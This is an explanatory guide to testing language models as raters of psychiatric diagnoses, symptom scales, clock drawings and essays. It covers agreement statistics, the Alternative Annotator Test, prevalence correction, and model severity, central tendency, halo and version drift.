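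According to *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the study, the researchers turned the trees into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time. Each answer led to the next question or to a diagnosis. The researchers refined the questions on a separate set of cases because the models misread some terms, including "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel foreign to the person who has them.

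With the open question, GPT-4o found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. With the trees, 65.3% of its diagnoses were correct, so it overdiagnosed much less. It found 70.9% of the correct diagnoses, a drop that was not statistically significant. The trees made the diagnoses given more reliable in all six of the study's experiments, but in four they significantly reduced the share of correct diagnoses found. They are probably worth using in a tool that writes diagnoses into a record, but may not be in one that suggests possibilities to a psychiatrist.

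Newer models may need less help. In their later study, Sarma and colleagues followed the open question by having the model check its own diagnoses two at a time and decide whether the patient needed both. The table shows the number of diagnoses across all 106 vignettes.

| Model | Correct before check | Wrong before check | Correct after check | Wrong after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 | 133 | 121 | 79 |
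| GPT-4.1 | 125 | 108 | 120 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 127 | 86 | 121 | 67 |
| o3-pro, reasoning | 135 | 48 | 126 | 40 |

The check removed 54 of Gemini Flash's wrong diagnoses and three correct ones. For o3-pro, it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones. The researchers conclude that hand-written checks can still help reasoning models, but the o3-pro results give little reason to add one to that model. They didn't test decision trees on these models. Sarma told Dolan he would expect much worse performance in real-world diagnosis than on vignettes.

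Giving a model a rating scale helps only if the text contains the information needed to score it. In *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification*, Lin, Rasool and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots to diagnose autism, aphasia and depression from transcripts, with and without clinical rating scales, and found that the scales made little difference. The autism scale covers habits such as preferring to do things the same way each time, which a short language sample may not reveal. The chatbots also received a whole dataset at once, which is a poor way to get careful judgements about individuals. In the depression dataset, GPT-4o was right about 70.9% of participants, but 133 of the 189 had no diagnosis, so answering "no" every time would have been right about 70.4% of them.

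### How much the model should reason

Asking ordinary models to think step by step had mixed results in the PTSD study. It cut the largest Llama model's error from 13.80 to 11.35 but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's error from 10.95 to 11.59. Models trained to reason benefited more consistently from extra effort. Between the low and high settings, GPT-5's error fell from 8.18 to 7.72 and its correlation rose from 0.438 to 0.451, while its reasoning became nearly four times as long. GPT-5's gains were not statistically significant, though o3-mini's were. Someone using GPT-5 for thousands of interviews might reasonably choose the medium setting, which had an error of 7.89.

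The length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether its score is right. In the MADRS study, models tended to make smaller errors when they reasoned for longer than usual about a case, but errors were larger for models and cases with generally longer reasoning. Long reasoning can also reach the reply's length limit before the model gives a score.

### Counting invalid replies

A reply is invalid if it has no score, a score outside the scale, or a format that the software can't read. Kebe and colleagues gave each invalid reply the largest possible error, 6 points for an item and 60 for a total, so that a model could not gain by failing to answer. Kaliosis and colleagues left out the few replies they could not recover. When Google's content filter blocked two vignettes, Sarma and colleagues counted them as cases with no diagnoses.

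The rules for handling invalid totals can change a result considerably. Suppose a model gives a valid total for 95% of interviews, with an average error of 4 points. Leaving out the other 5% keeps the average error at 4.0 points, while counting each as an error of 60 points raises it to 6.8.

One reasoning model, Qwen 3 with 30 billion parameters, had an average error of 50.22 points when asked for the total, compared with 3.98 when the researchers added up its item scores. An error that large is hardly possible on a 60-point scale unless most of the replies were invalid. The exact number of invalid totals is unclear, because the "total" column in the published count of invalid replies is the sum of the ten item columns. Kebe and colleagues report that the nine models without reasoning gave no invalid replies, so the penalty for invalid replies does not explain the improvement for Qwen 2.5.

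A tester should report the share of invalid replies separately from the error on valid ones, and test the tool with the same fallback it will have in use. If the software prompts the model again after a failure, the tester should score the second reply. If a person takes over, the fallback uses staff time. The tester should also check which cases fail, because leaving them out makes the test too easy if they are mostly long interviews or very ill patients.

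## Building the expert reference and measuring agreement

A model's error is measured against human scores, so a test is only as good as those scores. The tester should first draw a random sample of the cases the tool will be used on, from the same clinics or schools, including difficult ones such as interviews held through an interpreter. A public dataset is a poor substitute, partly because the model may have been trained on it. If the random sample contains too few severe cases, the tester can add more, but must then report the results for severe cases separately or weight them to match their real share.

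At least three trained people should score every case using the same written scale. They can discuss practice cases first, but should then score alone, without seeing the others' scores or the model's. A rater who has seen the model give a case a 4 may find a 4 easier to justify, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. Having each rater rescore a few cases some weeks later shows how consistent that rater is.

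If the raters discuss their differences and settle on final scores, the tester should also keep the original scores. They show which cases were hard, and they are needed to measure how well the raters agreed before the discussion.

Testers must use cases outside the final test to write the prompt, choose worked examples and fit any rescaling. If they reword the prompt after seeing the results, they need new cases for the next test. When a person has more than one interview, as many of the inpatients in the MADRS study did, all that person's interviews should go into the same set, either development or test.

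### How far psychiatrists can disagree

Experts can disagree even when the rating procedure is careful. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four chat models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, with practice ratings and discussion. They then independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using a description of each score and without knowing which model wrote the reply.

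The study reports two measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, and researchers usually want at least 0.67.

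| Quality rated | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Seriousness of possible harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
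| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Disagreement was among the greatest on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

The ICCs make the disagreement look somewhat worse than these distances do, because even small differences between raters produce a low ICC when all the replies are of similar quality. But the differences on boundaries were large. Expert A's average score was 3.8 and Expert C's was 2.1. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Expert A scored 4.

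Interviews afterwards showed that the experts had applied different standards. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that one expert scored high where the others scored low. But a steady gap between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, and the small positive ICC suggests that their scores still rose and fell together slightly.

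A more basic problem with the harm ratings is that the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but treats Expert C's high harm scores as a sign that this expert saw more danger. Raters need to know before they start whether a high score means more harm or less.

### When an average is a fair reference

Averaging works well when raters apply the same standard and make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel, as errors on separate items do in a total. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k raters is approximately:

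k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For active listening, averaging three raters increases reliability from 0.295 to 0.556, and eight raters would be enough to pass 0.75. Boundaries would require 32. But averaging the scores of even 32 psychiatrists would not settle whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. Averaging Expert A's 4 and Expert C's 2 gives a 3, which follows neither expert's rule. With a larger panel, the average would depend on how many members held each view.

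Sometimes raters rank cases in the same order, but one scores consistently lower. Their average still keeps that order, although someone has to decide where to set the pass mark.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would remove disagreements like the one over boundaries, and they worry that long discussion would only teach experts to conform. They are probably right that training would not change what each psychiatrist considers good care. But an organisation testing a tool can decide that every reply must state that it comes from an AI, write this rule into the scale, and ask raters to apply it whatever their own preference. If it has no such policy, it can ask raters to describe their approach before they begin, as the researchers recommend, and report the model's agreement with each rater separately.

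The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and each rated every reply once. They judged the quality of chatbot replies, which is less clearly defined than a patient's score on a structured scale. The two experts in the PTSD study, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly. A tester therefore cannot use an agreement figure from another task.

### What each statistic measures

Suppose the experts have settled on scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 for five people, and the model scores each person one point lower.

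The correlation is a perfect 1.00, because a constant gap does not affect it, and the mean absolute error is 1 point. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the squared differences with those expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between matching scores ÷ average squared difference between all possible pairs)

The experts' score and the model's score for each item differ by 1, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of the experts' five scores with each of the model's five gives 25 pairs, with an average squared difference of 5. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5, or 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

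Now add a pass mark of 4. The experts pass three people, but the model gives one of them a 3 and fails that person. Sensitivity is the share of people who meet the reference standard that the model also identifies. Specificity is the share of people who do not meet it that the model correctly leaves out. (In screening, the people to identify are those with the condition.) Here is the same model beside a useless one that gives everyone a 4:

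| | Model scoring 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Model giving everyone 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | Cannot be calculated |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0 |
| Sensitivity at a pass mark of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Specificity at a pass mark of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The useless model has only slightly larger error and better sensitivity, so a supplier who reports a single statistic can make almost any model look good.

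Kappa also depends on how much the people in the sample vary. If the experts' scores are 4, 4, 5 and 5 and the model gives 3, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is still 1.00 and the error is still 1 point, but kappa falls to 0.33 because the people are more alike. A rule such as "kappa must exceed 0.70" is therefore easier to meet in a school with a wide range of ability than in one with a narrow range.

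Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off matter most for a tool that sorts people into groups, while the error in scale points and the correlation are more useful for one that tracks a patient's symptoms over months. Each figure also needs a confidence interval. If 100 test cases include 20 people with depression and the model finds 17 of them, its sensitivity is 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95.

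### Comparing the model with human raters

A kappa of 0.65 between a model and the experts would be excellent if the experts agree with each other at 0.60, and disappointing if they agree at 0.90. But the model and the experts have to be compared against the same kind of reference. If three raters are equally reliable and any two of them correlate at 0.50, a model exactly as good as one of them will correlate with the average of all three at about 0.61, because averaging removes some of the random error. The model then seems better than the raters only because it was compared with their average, while they were compared with each other. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out one rater at a time and comparing both that rater and the model with the rest.

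Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a test of whether a model can replace a human rater. It works as follows:

1. Have at least three people independently rate 50 to 100 cases, then set one rater aside.
2. For each case, measure the distance from the model's score to the remaining raters' scores, and do the same for the rater who was set aside. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference.
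3. Count the share of cases in which the model is at least as close as that rater, and the share in which the rater is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because human ratings cost more. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is higher than this reduced share by more than chance would explain.
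6. Repeat the comparison for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three raters give a patient 4, 4 and 6, and the model gives 4. When the third rater is set aside, the model matches the other two exactly, while the third rater is 2 points away from them, so the model wins the case. When the first rater is set aside, the model ties with that rater because both gave 4.

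Suppose that, over 100 cases, the model is at least as close in 78 and the rater in 80. The outcome then depends only on the allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, the test compares 0.78 with 0.60, and the model clearly wins (p ≈ 0.003). With an allowance of 0.1, it compares 0.78 with 0.70, and chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.11).

Giving the most expert raters the largest allowance is odd for clinical work. The reasoning suits researchers who need thousands of labels and cannot afford specialists, but in a clinic a wrong score can harm the patient. Calderon and colleagues accept that the consequences of mistakes can justify a smaller allowance, and that a dangerous task can justify a stricter pass rule. In their experiments, with models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, almost nothing passed once the allowance fell below 0.05. A clinic should choose its allowance and pass rule before it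 sees the results.

The test counts how often the model is closer than the psychiatrist, but it doesn't measure how far off the model is the rest of the time. A model that is usually slightly closer can pass even if it occasionally rates a suicidal patient as healthy, so the tester also has to examine the largest errors individually.

Test results can also mislead when most of the expert scores are the same. On one task, rating whether summaries were consistent with their source, experts gave the top score 89% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B passed largely because it gave top scores about as often, although its correlation with the experts over the whole dataset was 0.12. A screening sample in which nine people in ten are healthy carries the same risk. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight.

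They also recommend testing each score separately. On photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed the test for colour-related features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

The original test compares the model with each rater individually, so each person must score at least 30 cases. This is a practical obstacle in hospitals, where dozens of clinicians may each rate only a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They take any three ratings of each case, replace one with the model's, and check whether the three still agree about as well. They repeat this many times with randomly drawn cases and ratings. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If Krippendorff's alpha for the human raters is 0.60, for example, it may fall no lower than 0.56 with the model included.

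With step-by-step prompts, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95. About 100 cases were often enough. On Loneliness, a text dataset, the human raters' agreement was 0.90 and no model passed with step-by-step prompts. Replacing one rater with the best model cut agreement to 0.61, although the models included recent ones from OpenAI and Google.

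Both tests become less informative when the human raters agree poorly. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they advise against using the test below 0.2. Of the eight qualities in the psychiatrist study, only active listening, at 0.209, meets that threshold. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the raters share.

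### Correcting an estimated rate

Organisations often want to know how many people have a condition without needing to identify them. A university, for example, might use a model to estimate how many students are depressed. The share the model flags usually differs from the true share, but the university can correct it if it knows the model's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are depressed, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 170 of the 200, along with 80 of the other 800. The total is 250, so the observed rate is 25% when the true rate is 20%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978, works backwards:

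true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models that mark answers right or wrong, and shows when the raw rate is too high or too low. In this example, false alarms and missed cases cancel out when the true rate is 40%. Below that, false alarms outnumber missed cases, so the raw rate is too high. Above it, the raw rate is too low. If 60% of students were depressed, for instance, the raw rate would be 55%.

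The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimates too:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) ÷ n + rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ a + (1 − rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ b] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

In this formula, n is the number of people the model scored, while a and b are the numbers of rated test cases with and without the condition. "Observed" is the raw rate and "rate" is the corrected one. With n = 1,000, a = 20 and b = 80, the 95% interval around 20% runs from about 11% to 29%. Scoring a million students would narrow it only to about 12–28%. To narrow it further, the university needs more cases rated by people. The raw rate of 25% would have a much tighter interval, about 22–28%, but it would exclude the true figure.

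*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from HIV testing. A rapid test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The Rogan-Gladen correction lowered this estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

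The correction assumes that the reference standard is right, or at least that the raters have resolved their disagreements. It also assumes that the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in the new group as in the test cases. The formula still works if depression is rarer in the new group, but if it is also milder, the model will probably miss a larger share of cases. A model with a specificity of 0.90 should flag around 10% of people even where nobody is ill, so an observed rate of 8% gives a corrected rate of about −3%. Chance can produce a negative rate in a small sample, but in a large one the error rates have probably changed.

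Comparisons between groups are especially vulnerable when the model's error rates differ between them. Suppose 20% of students are depressed at each of two colleges, but the model's specificity is 0.90 at the first and 0.95 at the second. The model flags 21% of students at the second college, and correcting that figure with the first college's specificity gives 14.7%, a false difference of about five points between the colleges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the same problem when researchers compare several models using one set of error rates, and finds that the bias can become severe when the judge is weak. At a true rate of 20%, an error of 0.02 in specificity moves the corrected figure by about 2 points for the model in this example, but would move it by about 8 points if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60.

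No version of the formula can repair an individual result. Of the 250 students flagged, 170 are depressed and 80 are not, and nothing in the calculation indicates who belongs to which group. A flagged student has a 68% chance of being depressed, according to the standard formula in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*:

chance = sensitivity × rate ÷ (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))

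If only 5% of students were depressed, 31% of those flagged by the same model would be depressed. With enough rated cases, the university could still publish a sound estimate of the rate of depression, but it could not treat a flag as a diagnosis.

### Kinds of validity

A model can agree closely with experts and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists therefore look for several kinds of evidence that a score measures what it is meant to measure. Kaliosis and colleagues distinguish three kinds that apply to ratings based on language.

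Convergent validity is agreement with another accepted measure of the same quality. If a model's depression scores rise and fall with those of trained MADRS raters, that is evidence of convergent validity. All the agreement statistics above provide such evidence when the reference is an accepted measure.

A score has discriminant validity if it is specific to the quality it is meant to measure. A depression score should correlate more strongly with depression than with anxiety or general distress. Some overlap is normal because depressed people are often anxious, and the experts' scores show how much to expect. If their depression and anxiety ratings correlate at 0.60 and the model's at 0.85, the model is probably responding to general distress. For essays, researchers can check whether the model's scores correlate more strongly with length than the teachers' scores do.

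Criterion validity is the relationship between a score and an outcome outside the assessment, such as between depression scores and a later need for hospital care. The PTSD estimates, for example, predicted participants' future spending on mental health care. Of the three, only criterion validity could show that a model is better than its expert reference, but testing it takes time and the results can mislead. If clinicians see the model's scores and treat the patients who score highest, treatment will keep some of them out of hospital, and an accurate score will look like a poor predictor. To prevent this, the organisation should store the scores during the trial without showing them to the clinicians, who continue to assess patients in the usual way.

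## Checking for harshness, narrowed scores and version changes

A model can rank people in the right order and still fail most of those who should pass. As the five-score example showed, a constant gap between the model's scores and the experts' does not affect the correlation. A low kappa does not show whether the model scored too high or too low.

People who run exams have long checked human raters for other faults. They look for severity, a tendency to score everyone lower or higher than the reference, and for central tendency, which means avoiding the ends of the scale. They also look for halo, the overall impression that may have linked the participants' own answers in the PTSD study, and for drift, a change in a rater's standards over time. The same checks work on models and are easier to run, because a model can score every case as often as the tester likes.

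### Equal correlations, unequal scores

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran these checks on 12 models from four developers, using 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection. An ENEM essay receives 0 to 200 points for each of five skills, in steps of 40, for a total of 0 to 1,000. The models scored each essay at least three times.

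Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any scores. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, who relied heavily on language models for analysis and drafting. All the scores are public, so others can check the results.

To measure severity, the tester subtracts the human score from the model's score for each essay and averages the differences. Across 12 models scoring the same ENEM essays, the averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below. But the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows four of the models, with the square root of the average squared error as the typical error.

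| Model | Average difference from human score | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of the 12, so a school that chose a model by correlation would get one that marked essays 147 points too low on average.

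Trained raters differ much less than the models do. On each of the four ASAP essay sets, two trained raters' average scores were at most 1% of the scale apart, while the models' averages were spread over 15–33% of it. Every model also gave lower scores than the raters did. The ENEM scores are a weaker reference because they come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who the raters were. If those raters were lenient, the models are less harsh than they look, but the 219-point gap between models remains.

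Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest change in kappa was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. This null result does not rule out small changes in the ranking, but it suggests that severity matters less for choosing between models than for interpreting a score of 600.

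Severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording the English instructions considerably changed how the models ranked by harshness, but rewording the Portuguese ones had little effect. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on essays scored from 1 to 6. Adding full descriptions of each score to the prompt cut the model's average gap from −0.39 to −0.05. On a set of essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits, the same change widened the gap from −0.66 to −0.83.

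The average over all traits can also hide large differences between them. With the short prompt, the model scored the learners' grammar 1.04 points too low but their cohesion only 0.12 too low. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgave errors when the meaning was clear. A tester should therefore measure severity for each trait, using the exact prompt the tool will use.

A large gap takes only a few essays to detect. Kucia and colleagues added essays five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average gap excluded zero. Five essays were usually enough for the learners' set, whereas the gap of −0.05 took 515 essays in one part of the data and 1,460 in the other. However, stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms, and five essays give only a rough estimate of a gap's size, so it is safer to fix the number of essays in advance.

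### Separating the rater from the case

Comparing averages works when every rater scores every case. In a hospital, a clinician with high average scores may be a lenient judge of symptoms or may simply see sicker patients. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the two. Its many-facet version gives the odds of a score k over the score just below it:

ln(probability of k ÷ probability of k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

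Here θ is how much of the quality the case has, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the item, and α is the rater's severity. τₖ is the added difficulty of getting the higher of the two neighbouring scores rather than the lower. A harsher rater has a higher α and is less likely to give the higher score.

In the essay study, α was −0.38 for Llama 3.3 and 2.34 for Sonnet 4.6. With this difference of 2.72, Llama's odds of giving an essay the higher rather than the lower of two neighbouring scores are exp(2.72), or about 15, times Sonnet's. If Llama would give the higher score 80% of the time, Sonnet would give it about 21% of the time for the same essay.

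*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the model to test whether nine language models use a rating scale as people do. The language models answered ten questions about social media comments, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. A scale built from their answers alone put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.916). But the language models had a much higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanised someone or called for violence or genocide.

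All nine models rated comments as more hateful overall than the median human rater did. They were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but their ratings on the three most extreme questions were too low. Subtracting a constant from every answer would correct the ratings that were too high but make the low ones less accurate.

The thresholds between scores (τₖ) can also be out of order. Each should be higher than the one before, since "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree". On the three extreme questions, the models' thresholds were not in this order. When that happens, at least one middle answer is never the most likely, whatever the comment, so a five-point question works more like one with fewer answers. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), so an agreement check would not have revealed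 the problem. The questions may be partly responsible, because the people who built the human scale had already cut the genocide question to two answers for a similar reason.

Reversing the question order made four of the nine models significantly harsher. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal nearly halved the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. A tool that requests several scores in one prompt should keep them in the order used in testing.

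### Scores that avoid the ends

The tester can check for central tendency by comparing the spread of the model's scores with the experts' and calculating the average error at each reference score. A model with this fault scores weak cases too high and strong ones too low.

The second check can give a false alarm, because human scores contain errors too. An essay given a top mark by one person may have been scored a little too high, so a second person would tend to score it lower, an effect called regression to the mean. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used the same learners' essays, found that when one human rater's score rose by one point, another's rose by only about half a point. When the raters' combined score rose by one point, automated judges' scores rose by as little as 0.14 points on some traits. This comparison slightly favours the judges, since a combined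 score contains less error than a single rater's.

Sunkavalli found that the models seemed to narrow the score range greatly on the ENEM essays, scoring the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 too low. The ASAP essays allowed a fairer check because each had two raters. Sunkavalli grouped these essays by the first rater's score and measured the models' errors against the second's. The models clearly narrowed the range on two of the four sets, didn't narrow it on a third, and widened it on the fourth. A tester therefore can't assume that a model narrows the range, and needs two independent human scores per case to find out.

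Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied the problem in the Clock Drawing Test, in which a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores it from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can point to cognitive impairment, and in this study a score of 3 or less counted as a sign of it. The researchers gave four general models a description of each score and 597 drawings from a survey of older Americans, with about 100 at each score. They also trained a vision model, which judges only images, on other drawings from the survey.

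| Rater | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained vision model | 0.52 | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 97% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 99% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 81% | 96% | 31% |

GPT-5 does about as well as the vision model on the share of scores within one point, but that measure doesn't count many of its errors at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0. Of the 100 that should have scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Any imperfect rater will show some of this, because a wrong score at either end can only be too close to the middle. GPT-5 showed more than the vision model, with 34.0% of its scores too close to the middle, compared with 25.6%. The same pattern appeared on 386 drawings from Thailand.

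The researchers tried two remedies. Adding 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score, cut GPT-5's mean absolute error to 0.56. The model correctly scored 52% of the 5s but still only 41% of the 0s, up from 35%. For the second remedy, the researchers removed all medical language, in case the model was avoiding anything that resembled a diagnosis. The error rose to 0.82, and the model correctly scored only 5% of the 5s.

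Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can use the extreme scores but avoids them, and they point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. That result fits at least as well with GPT-5 not separating 4s from 5s as the human raters did, since it gave a 5 to a similar number of drawings (22) that deserved one. The prompt called a 4 "reasonably accurate" and a 5 an "accurate depiction", and the line between them is a convention that examples can teach. Avoidance is more plausible at the bottom of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved one and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell them apart, but its threshold for giving a 0 was too strict.

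Moving a drawing from 0 to 1, or from 5 to 4, does not affect screening, because the drawing stays on the same side of the cut-off. The other three models had low specificity because they gave a 3 or less to many drawings that deserved a 4 or 5. Gemini did this to about 144 of 200, so a clinic that used it for a first check would send most people with good drawings for further tests. Errors at the ends of the scale matter more to a clinician who follows a patient over time, because a decline from 1 to 0 might not show. Zhang and colleagues advise against using these models as the only rater where the extreme scores matter.

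### Whether preference training is the cause

Human raters often avoid extreme scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn to do the same through preference training, but they did not test this. The evidence does not show that training models to please makes them lenient in general, because the direction of their errors changes with the task. Chat models were mostly harsh on essays. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o rated depression too high in 36.9% of English cases and too low in 18.5%. Models that rate other models' answers tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that they often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the better answer in a pair, and only slightly less to the worse one.

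The few comparisons of base and tuned models concern other kinds of judgement. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models whether legal wording covered a described situation. Tuning widened the range of probabilities the models used. It also pushed the 8-billion-parameter Llama towards "not covered" and the 70-billion-parameter version towards "covered". *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that tuned models' answers to survey questions varied less than people's when the researchers repeated each question 200 times. This does not show that tuning narrows scores, because a model that gives the same answer each time can still use the whole scale across different cases.

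The tuned Llama in the PTSD study used the scale far better than its base version, but that comparison could not isolate the effect of preference training. None of these studies measured severity or central tendency just before and just after preference training, so the cause is not established.

### Halo in separate scores

Scores for grammar and organisation should correlate somewhat, because good writers tend to do well on both. To isolate halo, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the skill and the severity of the rater. If a language model scored one skill higher than predicted and tended to score the others higher than predicted too, Sunkavalli counted the leftover correlation as halo.

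The preregistered comparison suggested that the models showed more halo than trained raters, with an average of 0.26 against 0.15. But the models had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones, on different skills. When the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

| ASAP essay set | Models, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
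| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the results of the first, and considers the question open. The raters' own figures changed greatly depending on whether the calculation included the models, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

Asking for each skill's score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. This is worth doing when a teacher will act on the separate scores, though reducing the halo effect does not by itself make them more accurate.

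### When the model changes

A model's scoring standards can change suddenly when the supplier updates it, whereas human raters' standards drift gradually. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
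| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in no consistent direction. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote just as well. All the models ran on Amazon's cloud service, so changes in its software may have contributed.

Kappa also changed clearly in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that such shifts in scores would leave agreement unchanged. Monitoring kappa can therefore reveal an update, but it requires more essays than comparing average scores and does not show whether scores rose or fell.

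### Anchor cases

Anchor cases have trusted human scores, and the tester keeps them to correct a model and check it again later. They are different from the anchors that describe each score on a scale. The simplest correction subtracts the model's average error on the anchor cases from all its scores. This reduced the typical error across the 12 models from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, and to 160 with 100. Matching the spread of scores as well as the average reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too few to fit it reliably.

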